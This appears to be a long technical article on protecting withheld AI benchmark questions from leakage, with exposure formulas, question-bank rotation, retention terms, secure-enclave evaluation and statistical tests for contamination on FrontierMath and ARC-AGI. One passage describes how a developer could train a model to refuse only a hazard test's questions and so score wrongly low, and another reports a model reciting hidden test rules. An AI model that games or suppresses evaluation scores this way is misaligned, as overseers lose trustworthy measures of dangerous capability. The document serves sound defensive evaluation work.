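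| Route | Does a larger set raise the share exposed? | Do more runs raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, reviewers, human test-takers | Only if people can see more than their own part | No |
| Published samples | No | No |
| A funder's right of access | No | No |
| Graders | Only if more graders each see the whole set | Yes |
| Prompts to a developer's servers | No | Yes |
| Search tools used during a test | No | Yes |

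### Size matters less than use

The table says "no" for servers because a larger set sends more questions but doesn't put each one at greater risk. Suppose that each time a question reaches a developer, it has a chance $q$ of ending up in training data. One run of $n$ questions then leaks $nq$ of them on average, which is a share of $q$, whatever the size of the set. After $r$ runs the expected share is

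$$1-(1-q)^r$$

If $q$ is 1%, the expected share of questions exposed is 1% after one run, about 10% after ten and about 40% after fifty. If the developer's logs leak all at once or not at all, the expected share is the same, but the actual share varies more. In both cases, a set of 400 questions loses the same share on average as a set of 100 and gives a more precise score.

Exposure through people is different, because a larger set usually needs more writers. Suppose an owner hires 40 writers instead of ten, and each has a 1% chance of passing on whatever they can see. If everyone can open one shared file, the chance that somebody gives away the whole set rises from about 10% to 33%. The owner can avoid this extra risk by letting each writer see only their own questions, which keeps the expected share exposed at 1%.

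Collecting ten answers per question makes comparisons between versions much more precise, but it also means sending every prompt ten times. If the developer keeps or deletes the batch as a whole, this repetition hardly changes the share of questions leaked, although it does increase the number of copies. Trask and colleagues cite evidence that contamination inflates scores more when there is more of it and when the model is larger.

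The number of leaked questions, $nq$, grows with the size of the set. Unlike ordinary exam questions, leaked hazard questions are harmful even apart from their effect on the score. A thief who takes 400 questions with answers gets four times as many pointers to difficult steps as one who takes 100, and the fuller list may also show how the steps fit together. The owner can limit this risk by storing the questions in several places and keeping the answers separate.

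### Adding leakage to the margin of error

Chance and leakage produce different kinds of error. Chance pushes a score up or down and shrinks as the set grows. Leakage usually pushes it in one direction and doesn't shrink. If a share $s$ of the questions has leaked and the model's success rate on each is $g$ higher as a result, the score is off by $sg$ on average. The mean squared error is roughly

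$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (sg)^2$$

and its square root is the typical total error.

Suppose a model with a true score of 50% takes a 400-question test. Half of the questions have leaked, and the model scores 20 points higher on those. Chance contributes an error of 2.5 points and leakage contributes 10, for a root-mean-square error of 10.3 points. A clean set of 50 questions has an error of 7.1 points, so it is more accurate. Expanding the larger set to 4,000 questions would still leave an error of about 10 points if half of the new questions leaked too.

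But a large set can still be more accurate than a small clean one after many of its questions leak. A score from 400 questions remains more accurate than one from 50 clean questions until leakage shifts it by about 6.6 points. If the model has fully memorised the leaked answers, its success rate on those questions rises from 50% to 100%, and about 53 leaked questions would cause that shift. If leakage raises the success rate on those questions by only 10 points, about two thirds of the set would have to leak.

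Educational testers use the same two factors. According to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of software that writes exam questions, the bias from disclosed questions depends on what percentage of them the exam reuses and how much their difficulty has changed. The review adds that disclosed questions become worse at separating strong candidates from weak ones, an effect the formula leaves out.

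With hazard questions, $g$ can also be negative, because an AI developer may prefer a low score on a weapons test. A developer that had the questions could train its model to refuse or forget only those, while keeping the related knowledge. This could happen without any intent to cheat, since a safety team might simply use flagged prompts as examples of what the model should decline. Because of the square in the formula, positive and negative values of $g$ add equally to the total error. But a wrongly low score is the more dangerous mistake here, so exposure is worse for a hazard threshold than the total error suggests.

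### How much a leaked question gains

Outsiders rarely know what a model trained on, which makes $g$ hard to measure. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, avoided this problem by creating the leaks. The experiment used 2,048 programming tasks, half database queries and half Python. Each task offered four options, and the correct one depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task. Without that fact, a model could only guess and would score about 25%.

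Singh then trained pairs of adapters, which are small add-ons to a model whose own weights stay fixed. One adapter in each pair was trained on the private facts for half the tasks, and the other on the facts for the remaining half. Each fact appeared in two formats, 32 times each. Within each pair, every task's answer was therefore in only one adapter's training data, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not affect the comparison.

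| Model and tasks | Score without exposure | Score with exposure | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 (2.8–3.7) |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 (5.7–8.7) |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 (9.9–11.5) |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 (3.0–5.6) |

Paraphrasing the tasks left the gains almost unchanged, at 3.2 to 10.3 points. A deeper rewrite, which changed the structure of the database or the program's interface but not the logic, cut the gain by roughly half or more in two of the four cases and didn't reduce it in the other two. A test's owner therefore can't count on rewording to make a leaked question usable again.

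The finding that gains exist is more transferable than their sizes. Singh fixed the strength of the adapters in advance, at settings between 0.28 and 0.44, and the gains depend partly on that choice. The tasks also gave a model no honest way to reach the right answer, whereas real hazard questions test knowledge that a model may have learned elsewhere.

Leaks in released models can be far more complete. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. It gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing. Some models then produced other questions from the same test. A question counted as leaked only if the wording, the options and the reference answer all matched.

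Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including a typing error in one of them, and 35% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of the HumanEval problems and none of the GPQA questions. When the study marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell by 16.6 points, which moved it from first place to last. Its HumanEval score fell from 100% to under 4%. DeepSeek's average fell by 1.5 points. These drops overstate how much leakage raised the scores, because the model could surely have solved some of the leaked problems unaided.

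The same study found signs of leakage in later training. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test for AI agents, asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and its hidden checks limit the range of each of the four voices. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges, although the instructions contained none of them. During ordinary attempts, the model stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

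HumanEval and GPQA are public, so we can learn little from these results about how often a withheld set leaks. The results do show that $g$ can range from a few points to nearly the whole distance to 100%.

### Drawing each test from a bank

An owner with more questions than one test needs can treat them as a question bank, the whole stock from which the questions for each test come. Suppose the bank holds $N$ questions and every test is a random draw of $n$. A given question misses one test with probability $1-n/N$ and misses $k$ tests with that probability multiplied by itself $k$ times. The expected share of the bank seen after $k$ tests is therefore

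$$1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^k$$

Any two tests share $n^2/N$ questions on average, because each of the $n$ questions in one has an $n/N$ chance of being in the other.

If each test draws 50 questions at random from a bank of 200, then on average two tests share 12.5 questions, and four tests given to one developer expose 68% of the bank. The table compares random draws with one fixed set of 50 and with four separate sets of 50 used in turn. Each percentage is the share of a test's questions that the developer has already received.

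| | One fixed set | Random draws | Four sets in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Test 2 | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Test 3 | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| Test 4 | 100% | 58% | 0% |
| Test 5 | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Different questions exposed after four tests | 50 | 137 | 200 |

Separate sets give four tests made up entirely of questions the developer hasn't seen, but leave none for a fifth. They also expose the largest amount of hazardous material, four times as much as the fixed set. Random draws are a poor compromise, because the developer already knows more than half of the questions in the fourth test and, after that test, has received over two thirds of the bank.

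The advantage of separate sets comes from using them in turn. If the evaluator picked one of the four at random each time, the chance that the next one had already been used would be $1-(3/4)^k$, the same as the share of questions seen under random draws. *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools* (Zhang and Chang, 2005) studies the general version of this problem for exams whose candidates share questions. It derives the conditions under which several pools expose a candidate to fewer compromised questions, on average, than one pool.

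A fourth option is to ask all 200 questions every time. For a true score of 50%, this reduces the standard error from 7.1 points to 3.5, but it exposes every question in the first test. By the error formula, the full bank is still more accurate than a fresh set of 50 if earlier exposure has moved its score by less than about 6.1 points. If gains of the size Singh measured applied to every question, some would be below that threshold and others above it. An evaluator who trusts the developer's handling of prompts should probably ask all 200 questions, and one who doesn't should keep using fresh sets.

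An evaluator who uses a new set for each version can still make a paired comparison by running the old version on the new set, as long as the old version is still available. This reveals nothing extra, because the developer is about to receive those questions anyway.

When questions share a scenario, seeing one gives away part of the others, so the way questions are drawn affects exposure. Suppose the bank's 200 questions come from 40 scenarios of five. Drawing 50 questions individually at random exposes about 77% of the scenarios in a single test. Drawing ten whole scenarios exposes only 25%, but makes the test less precise. With a correlation of 0.3 within a scenario, the ten-scenario test is as precise as about 23 independent questions, compared with 39 for the individual draw.

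### What exam boards have learned

Testing companies faced these problems in the 1990s, when they moved from printed papers to computerised exams that candidates could sit on almost any day. The best-documented failure involved the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American graduate schools use for admissions. Its adaptive version appeared in November 1993. According to FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*, which draws on court papers, the Educational Testing Service (ETS) used a single pool of questions until September 1994 and a second pool for the next three months. Two ETS test developers had warned a year before the launch that groups might memorise parts of the pool and combine them.

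*ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that Kaplan, a test-preparation company, sent 22 people to take the computerized GRE to show how easy it was to cheat, and that they came back with parts of about 200 questions. This took only a few weeks, according to *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (Los Angeles Times, 1994), and ETS suspended the test. In *Computerized GRE halted* (The Dartmouth, 1995), a Kaplan representative said that ETS had enlarged the pool from 600 questions to 1,000 after a first complaint, and that Kaplan had wanted 10,000.

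More security measures followed, but the reuse of questions continued. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) reports that during the 2001–02 academic year, candidates in China, South Korea and Taiwan posted memorised questions online, and an unknown number of later candidates greatly improved their verbal scores.

A large pool protects an exam only if the exam uses all of it. Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, showed why. A question's exposure rate is the share of tests in which it appears. When there are many tests, the average share of questions that two of them have in common is approximately

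$$\frac{n}{N}+\frac{N}{n}S^2$$

where $S^2$ is the variance of the exposure rates across the bank. Random draws make all the rates equal, so $S^2$ is zero and the overlap is $n/N$. Adaptive tests keep choosing the most informative questions, which makes the rates very unequal. In one simulation that Chen and colleagues cite, doubling the bank from 360 questions to 720, with tests of 30, reduced the overlap only from 37% to 34%. Random draws would have given 8% and 4%. An evaluator who always picks the 50 best hazard questions from a bank of 200 has, in effect, one fixed set of 50.

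Chen and colleagues also give the bank sizes needed to reach common security targets. An overlap of 15%, a figure proposed for college admissions tests, requires a bank at least 6.7 times as long as the test, and an overlap of 10% requires one ten times as long. For a hazard test of 50 questions, those banks would hold about 335 and 500 questions, both much larger than the bank of 200.

The standard remedy for uneven use is the Sympson-Hetter method. The computer selects a question, then shows it only with a certain probability, which is lower for questions it selects often. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* gives the example of showing a question to at most 20% of test-takers. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) notes that the method may do little to bring neglected questions into use. *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing*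 (Yi, Zhang and Chang, 2006) simulated organised theft and found that information-based selection with Sympson-Hetter was the most vulnerable of the three methods compared. It also found that theft did the most damage early in a pool's life.

Rotation is the main alternative. Barrada, Olea and Abad (2008), in *Rotating Item Banks versus Restriction of Maximum Exposure Rates*, simulated 25-question tests drawn from banks of 2,100 questions. Splitting a bank into seven parts and rotating them cut the overlap to about a fifth and raised the typical error in a candidate's estimated ability by only 0.02 of the standard deviation of candidates' abilities. Rotation did slightly better than exposure limits on the undivided bank.

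When a question set is split into parts, the parts have to be equally good. *Constructing Rotating Item Pools for Constrained Adaptive Testing* (Ariel, Veldkamp and van der Linden, 2002) describes a method that groups questions close in difficulty and discrimination, then assigns one question from each group to each pool, so that the pools are about equally informative. The owner of 200 hazard questions could do something similar by hand, sorting them into fifty groups of four on similar topics and assigning one question from each group to each of four sets.

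Exposure limits work much less well for AI models than for human candidates. A human candidate sees only a small part of the question bank and remembers even less, so thieves have to organise. A developer's server receives every question in the test and can store all of them perfectly. One run of a hazard test on one proprietary model therefore exposes the questions as much as Kaplan's 22 people did. The effective protection is to control which questions a developer receives and what it keeps.

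### Access tiers and retention terms

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, sorts its tasks by who can see them. Its *Official Testing Policy* describes a public set for research and two hidden sets, one semi-private and one private. The foundation runs the semi-private set on frontier models through their developers' servers. It uses the private set for a competition and gives access only to a few trusted parties. In ARC-AGI-2, each hidden set has 120 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), so the difference in security between them isn't due to size.

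The foundation requires every provider it tests to agree to zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't keep the prompts or answers. It calls the set semi-private because it acknowledges that limited leakage is still possible over time. It turns off web search, tests only selected models, and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also compares public and semi-private scores to check for overfitting. Replacing a hazard set every year would be difficult because few experts can write the questions, which remain dangerous after they are retired.

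Retention agreements can stop applying when a model becomes more capable. Anthropic now keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 under this rule, and that some other evaluators withheld their prompts. The foundation's refusal evidently wasn't final, since The Decoder's later comparison includes Fable 5.

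By November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* offered eligible customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models for their internal business applications. This offer may not cover outside testing. Anthropic was also introducing a system that lets customers hold the monitoring data. OpenAI still offers zero retention. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that staff can't review the content, except images flagged as child sexual abuse. A new automated system looks for misuse across requests and passes on only limited signals, such as an alert's category and severity.

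Zero-retention terms protect hazard questions less than they protect ARC's puzzles. Anthropic's zero-retention arrangements make an exception for content it needs to comply with law or combat misuse, and under its ordinary terms it keeps flagged prompts for up to two years. Misuse filters are designed to flag questions such as how to make a virus more transmissible. One evaluator reported that nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused on Fable 5. Even if an evaluator copies ARC's agreement word for word, the developer could therefore keep the dangerous prompts after deleting the rest.

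A developer can keep a prompt without training on it. OpenAI, for example, says it doesn't train on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in, but the evaluator has to take the developer's word for that.

### Double-blind evaluation

Trask and colleagues try to replace most of that trust with hardware. Their method runs the model and the questions together inside a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory with keys that no software can read out. Even the company that owns the machine can't see the contents. The process has seven steps:

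1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares the questions and scoring code.
2. One of them rents the enclave from a cloud provider. The only special power this brings is the ability to switch it off.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of all its software and checks that it matches what they expect.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the test.
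5. Each uploads the real material and may black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each reviews the other's code. A tool confirms that the blacked-out parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever parties they chose.

A first trial in 2024, with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, used GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. The 2026 pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, on one Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. They covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks and other subjects.

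The pilot also limited the risk of people leaking the prompts. Outside suppliers wrote them under non-disclosure agreements, and the benchmark's working groups generally did not see the prompts. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI systems, encrypted the prompts, then decrypted and graded the outputs. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test on the same model with its own private prompts about harmful content.

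The setup still requires some trust. The encryption is secure only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude, and in the pilot the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model. Google's own services signed and verified the software fingerprint. Outsiders can't reproduce the published builds of the enclave's operating system, so they can't confirm that the fingerprint matches the public source code. The largest gap is in step 6, where part of the code that handled the prompts was proprietary because rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI accepted this, knowing that nobody outside Google could inspect that code.

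The method adds less than 5% to the computation required, and Trask and colleagues found that the main burden was legal agreements and code review. They have not yet extended it to the largest models, which need many chips at once and are the most likely to have dangerous knowledge.

If the method becomes routine for those models, an evaluator will have much less reason to divide a question bank. Further runs would no longer reveal the questions to the developer, so the evaluator could ask all 200 every time and get a standard error of 3.5 points instead of 7.1. The developer would still learn something from the scores.

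## Telling from scores whether questions have leaked

The standard check for leakage compares a model's score on questions its developer could have seen, such as a public set, with its score on withheld questions of the same kind. A large gap suggests that the model has memorised answers. With the small sets now in use, the check detects only severe leakage, and a difference in difficulty between the two sets can create a gap or hide one.

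### Why the smaller set limits the check

When an evaluator compares two model versions, both can answer the same questions. Here one model answers two different sets, so pairing is impossible and the luck in each set adds to the total error. If the model scores $p_E$ on $n_E$ exposed questions and $p_W$ on $n_W$ withheld ones, the standard error of the gap is

$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_E(1-p_E)}{n_E}+\frac{p_W(1-p_W)}{n_W}}$$

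The smaller set contributes most of this error. With 50 withheld questions and scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the public and withheld scores is 10.0 points with 50 public questions, 7.9 with 200 and 7.2 with 1,000. An unlimited number of public questions would reduce it only to 7.1. WMDP has 1,273 public biosecurity questions and 122 withheld ones, and the withheld ones account for about 91% of the variance in the difference.

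Researchers who create the leak themselves can avoid this problem. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) compares clean and contaminated models on the same problems, so the large differences in difficulty between problems don't affect the comparison. An evaluator testing a finished model can't do this because they have no clean copy of it.

The table gives the smallest inflation of the exposed score, in percentage points, that the check detects with 80% power. The check uses the conventional 5% significance level because a false alarm is the worse mistake here. It is two-sided because the exposed score could also be too low if the model has learned to refuse those questions. The last column applies Miller's assumptions about repeated answers.

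| Withheld questions | Equal number of public questions | 1,000 public questions | Unlimited public questions | 1,000 public questions, ten answers each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44.3 | 31.6 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 28.0 | 20.3 | 19.8 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| 300 | 11.4 | 9.2 | 8.1 | 5.8 |

These figures are averages over the whole exposed set. If half the public questions leaked and the model gained 40 points on those, the average inflation would be 20 points, which a check with 50 withheld questions would just about detect. Singh measured much smaller gains from deliberate leaks, between 3 and 11 points. Even if all of 1,000 public questions had leaked and produced the largest of those gains, a check with 50 withheld questions would detect the leak only about 31% of the time with one answer per question, and 65% with ten.

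### A worked case from FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows how little a real comparison can settle. OpenAI can see 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the test, together with their solutions. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on all 48. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different ones in total, of which five were withheld and three were visible to OpenAI. (This is a mathematics result from 2025, and it serves here only to illustrate the statistics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that newer model's score on Tier 4 as 98%.)

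GPT-5 Pro solved 10.7% of the visible problems and 25% of the withheld ones. The visible score was 14.3 points lower, whereas leakage should have made it higher. Combining the Wilson intervals for the two scores gives a 95% interval for the gap (visible minus withheld) of about −37 to +7 points.

Fisher's exact test suits counts this small. It takes the eight solved problems as given and asks how often chance alone would divide them this unevenly between the two groups. If the groups were equally hard and nothing had leaked, the probability that exactly $k$ of the eight would be withheld ones is

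$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{28}{8-k}}{\binom{48}{8}}$$

For $k=5$ this is 13.5%. Adding the probabilities of all other outcomes that are no more likely gives a two-sided $P$ of 0.25, so the split is not unusual.

The test also had almost no chance of detecting leakage. With eight problems solved, the result would have been significant at the 5% level only if all eight had been visible ($P = 0.014$). With seven visible and one withheld, $P$ would have been 0.12.

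If the two groups were equally hard, the interval makes it unlikely that leakage raised the visible score by more than about 7 percentage points, or two of the 28 visible problems. But GPT-5 Pro solved only three of those 28, so the result is consistent with OpenAI's access having made no difference or having produced two of the three successes.

Later corrections changed the data too. Epoch AI credited GPT-5 Pro with one more problem after regrading in January 2026, but the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* doesn't list the problem's group. If this was a ninth solved problem, $P$ becomes 0.14 with the problem in the withheld group and 0.46 with it in the visible group. In the June 2026 revision, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If most of the faulty problems were in one group, that group would have looked harder than it was.

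Results from newer models suggest that the visible and withheld problems weren't equally hard. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 visible problems and ten of the 20 withheld ones. Epoch AI reasonably saw no evidence of overfitting, but Fisher's test gives $P = 0.027$, so chance is a doubtful explanation too. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro 25% on the visible problems and 55% on the withheld ones, a gap in the same direction that falls just short of significance. The models answered largely the same problems, so the two results aren't independent. The simplest explanation is that the withheld problems were easier for these models. If so, leakage could have raised the visible scores without lifting them above the withheld ones.

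In the three lower tiers, the gap was reversed. OpenAI has the statements of all 290 unpublished problems in those tiers but the solutions to only 237. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on those 237 and 42% on the 53 whose solutions Epoch AI withholds. This 10-point gap has a standard error of 7.5 points, and the 53 problems with withheld solutions contribute four fifths of its variance. The 95% interval runs from about −5 to +25 points, so the data are consistent with either no leakage or a great deal of it.

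### When one set is simply easier

It is hard to make two test sets equally difficult. The evaluation sets for the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles were meant to be, but when the ARC Prize Foundation tested five systems on the public and semi-private tasks, it found signs that the public ones were easier. The scores come from ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. The last column is the standard error for 400 public and 100 semi-private tasks.

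| System | Public | Semi-private | Gap in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's program search with GPT-4o | 42% | 43% | −1 | 5.5 |
| icecuber 2020 | 39% | 17% | 22 | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 | 2.5 |

ARC Prize offered four possible reasons for the gaps: small samples, leakage into the models' training, solutions fitted too closely to the public examples, and uneven difficulty. Icecuber, which won a 2020 competition, had by far the largest gap, three times Claude's 7 points. It searches through combinations of hand-written operations and isn't a language model, so it could not have memorised answers from web text, although its author could have tailored the operations to the public tasks. A gap as large as Claude's can therefore arise without leakage into training.

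Under its testing policy, the ARC Prize Foundation now accepts a new score from an outside submission only if the public and semi-private scores are in "good agreement". How close they have to be depends on the version. The last column of the table shows how much the gap between the two scores would vary by chance alone at a score of 50%, if the tasks were random draws.

| Version | Set expected to be easier | Largest gap accepted | Standard error of the gap |
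|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public | 10 points | 5.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Neither, closely matched | 3 points | at least 4.6 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | 15 points | up to 12.1 |

The 3-point band is narrower than the sampling error. Sampling error from the 120 semi-private tasks alone would put a system that scores 50%, and gained nothing from leaked questions, outside the band about half the time, although matching the sets for difficulty reduces this somewhat. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. Land attributes the 3.2-point gap to the usual drop in score on unfamiliar tasks, a zero-retention mode that disabled the model's tools, and OpenAI server failures during the official run. Chance would explain the gap equally well, since the standard error of the semi-private score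 is 4.1 points.

Land's point about tools applies to any comparison of this kind, because both sets must be run under the same conditions. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score on the same semi-private set was 62.7% with one harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with another. If an evaluator ran the public set with one harness and the withheld set with the other, a 37-point gap could appear without any leak.

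It is hard to predict even which set of questions will be more difficult. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the 25 public environments as intentionally easier for both humans and AI than the hidden ones, but the later testing policy describes the public set as harder than the semi-private one.

### Matching the difficulty

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) matched the sets in *ARC-AGI-2* more closely by testing candidate tasks on 407 people. They measured each task's difficulty by the share who fully solved it, then assigned tasks to the public, semi-private and private sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than 1 point. But the sets still differed in age, because new tasks went mainly to the hidden sets while previously published ones stayed public. Tasks that people find equally hard may also differ in difficulty for a model.

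Few people can take a hazard test, so matching question sets by human performance is less precise. If five experts answered every question in two sets of 50, random variation in their answers alone would give the difference in average difficulty between the sets a standard error of up to 4.5 points. The evaluator could instead write pairs of similar questions and split each pair between the sets. With a correlation of 0.3 within pairs, 50 pairs would lower the smallest detectable inflation from 28 points to about 23, but a leaked public question would reveal part of its withheld twin.

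Evaluators can also use other models to estimate how much of the gap between scores on two sets comes from difficulty. *ConStat* (2024) runs reference models on both sets to estimate the usual relationship between the scores. A model is suspect if its score on the exposed set is higher than that relationship predicts. The method allows the relationship to be curved, since a straight line can mislead, and repeatedly resamples the reference models to account for chance in which ones the evaluator chose.

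A simple version subtracts one reference model's result from the suspect model's result on each question, then compares the average difference between the two sets. This recovers some of the advantage of pairing. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.7 across questions, the standard error falls by 23%. At 0.5 it stays the same, but the correction for difficulty is still useful. For FrontierMath, the natural reference models are those from developers who can't see the 28 problems. If these models also do better on the 20 withheld problems, those problems are probably easier. But a reference model is only useful if it hasn't learned the exposed answers, and each one has to be run on the withheld questions too.

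### When the gap shrinks

The ARC Prize Foundation tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time and treats narrowing as a possible sign that the semi-private set has become exposed or overfitted. Models have already had every chance to learn the public tasks, so if the hidden score rises to match the public one, they may have learned the hidden tasks too. But the gap also shrinks when both scores approach 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a hidden score of 98.5% for several models on ARC-AGI-1 in November 2026, so their public scores could be at most 1.5 points higher.

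One experiment shows the ceiling effect without any new leakage. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports a preview of OpenAI's o3 tested on the public and semi-private sets at two levels of computing power. More computing power raised the public score from 82.8% to 91.5% and the semi-private score from 75.7% to 87.5%. The gap fell from 7.1 points to 4.0, although the model was unchanged.

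Comparing the odds of success, meaning the share of tasks solved divided by the share not solved, removes much of this effect. In the item response model, if two questions have the same discrimination, the ratio of their odds is the same at every level of ability. The preview's odds on public tasks were 1.55 times its odds on semi-private tasks with less computing and 1.54 times with more, so the relative difficulty of the two sets hardly changed. If a later model's ratio fell towards 1, leakage of the hidden set would become more plausible. But the ratio is imprecise near the ceiling. With 400 public and 100 semi-private tasks, the 95% interval around 1.54 runs from about 0.8 to 3.1.

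### Altered and recited questions

An evaluator can also change exposed questions slightly and compare scores on the altered and original versions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats an experiment that altered the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The analysis can pair each altered task with its original. But the alterations may make the tasks harder, and a model trained on similar tasks could also lose points without any leak. A small drop wouldn't prove that a model hadn't seen the questions, since some of the gains Singh measured remained even after a deep rewrite.

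Direct evidence of a leak is stronger than evidence from scores. If a model writes out a withheld question and answer that nobody gave it, one exact match can establish a leak that scores on 50 withheld questions would not reveal. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, an automatic judge found apparent hidden test rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor. Failing to find such evidence proves much less, because a model may have learned an answer without being able to recite the question, and safety training may stop it from reciting hazardous text.

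### What a fresh reserve set costs

The fairest way to check whether an old withheld set has leaked is to compare scores on it with scores on a reserve set of withheld questions that no model has ever received. If the owner chose the reserve at random from the same bank before the first test, the two sets differ in difficulty only by chance, and the standard error accounts for that. A reserve that other experts write years later may be harder or easier. In that case, the owner can also test a model version from before the old set's first use. That version can't have learned the old questions, so any gap between its scores on the two sets reflects difficulty or luck.

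The comparison is still unpaired, so it needs many questions. The table gives the approximate number needed in each set for 80% power, with scores near 50% and the same assumptions as before.

| Inflation of the old set's score | One answer per question | Ten answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 44 | 17 |
| 20 points | 98 | 39 |
| 10 points | 392 | 157 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 628 |

A larger old set reduces the number of fresh questions needed, but only up to a point. With ten answers per question, an owner trying to detect 10 points of inflation needs about 365 fresh questions if there are 100 old ones, or about 130 if there are 200. With one answer per question and 200 old questions, the owner needs more than 10,000 fresh ones.

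Suppose the owner of a bank of 200 questions holds back 50 as a reserve. Ordinary tests then use the other 150, which raises their standard error from 3.5 points to 4.1. Comparing scores on the reserve with scores on the other 150 can later detect inflation of about 23 points with one answer per question, or about 14 with ten. That would reveal a leak of most of the answers but miss a modest one.

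Each reserve question also works only once for each developer that receives it. Open-weight models that the evaluator runs privately are an exception, because the developer doesn't receive the questions. Dividing the 50 into five checks of ten would leave each check able to detect almost nothing, so it is better to save the whole reserve for a suspicious result, such as a sudden jump in a score on which a release decision depends.

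A lower score on the reserve set doesn't prove that anyone saw the old questions. A developer can also inflate the old score by repeatedly choosing between model versions by their scores on the old set.

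## What happens when one set is used on many model versions

Reusing a withheld set can distort its results even if no question leaks. Every version is tested on the same questions, so if those happen to be unrepresentative, every score is affected. Each further test also adds another chance of a wrong conclusion. Developers who make changes in response to the scores can fit their models to the set without seeing a question, which is called adaptive overfitting.

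### Luck that all versions share

If a 50-question set happens to contain too many questions that models find hard, every version tested on it will tend to score too low. For a true score of 40%, the standard error is 6.9 points. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of 0.5, half of the variance comes from luck that all versions share and half from luck specific to each version. Each half has a standard deviation of 4.9 points.

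Testing more versions averages out only the random error specific to each one. The average score of twenty equally capable versions has a standard error of 5.0 points when their errors have a correlation of 0.5, compared with 1.5 points if the errors were independent.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) found that the leading entries tended to be lucky or unlucky together in a contest on Kaggle, a platform where teams compete to build the most accurate prediction program. They randomly split the 8,400 test items that had decided the final ranking into two halves, compared the 50 leading entries' scores on each half, and repeated this 20 times. In any one split, most of the entries did better on the same half. Blum and Hardt attribute this to the leading entries using related methods and failing on roughly the same items.

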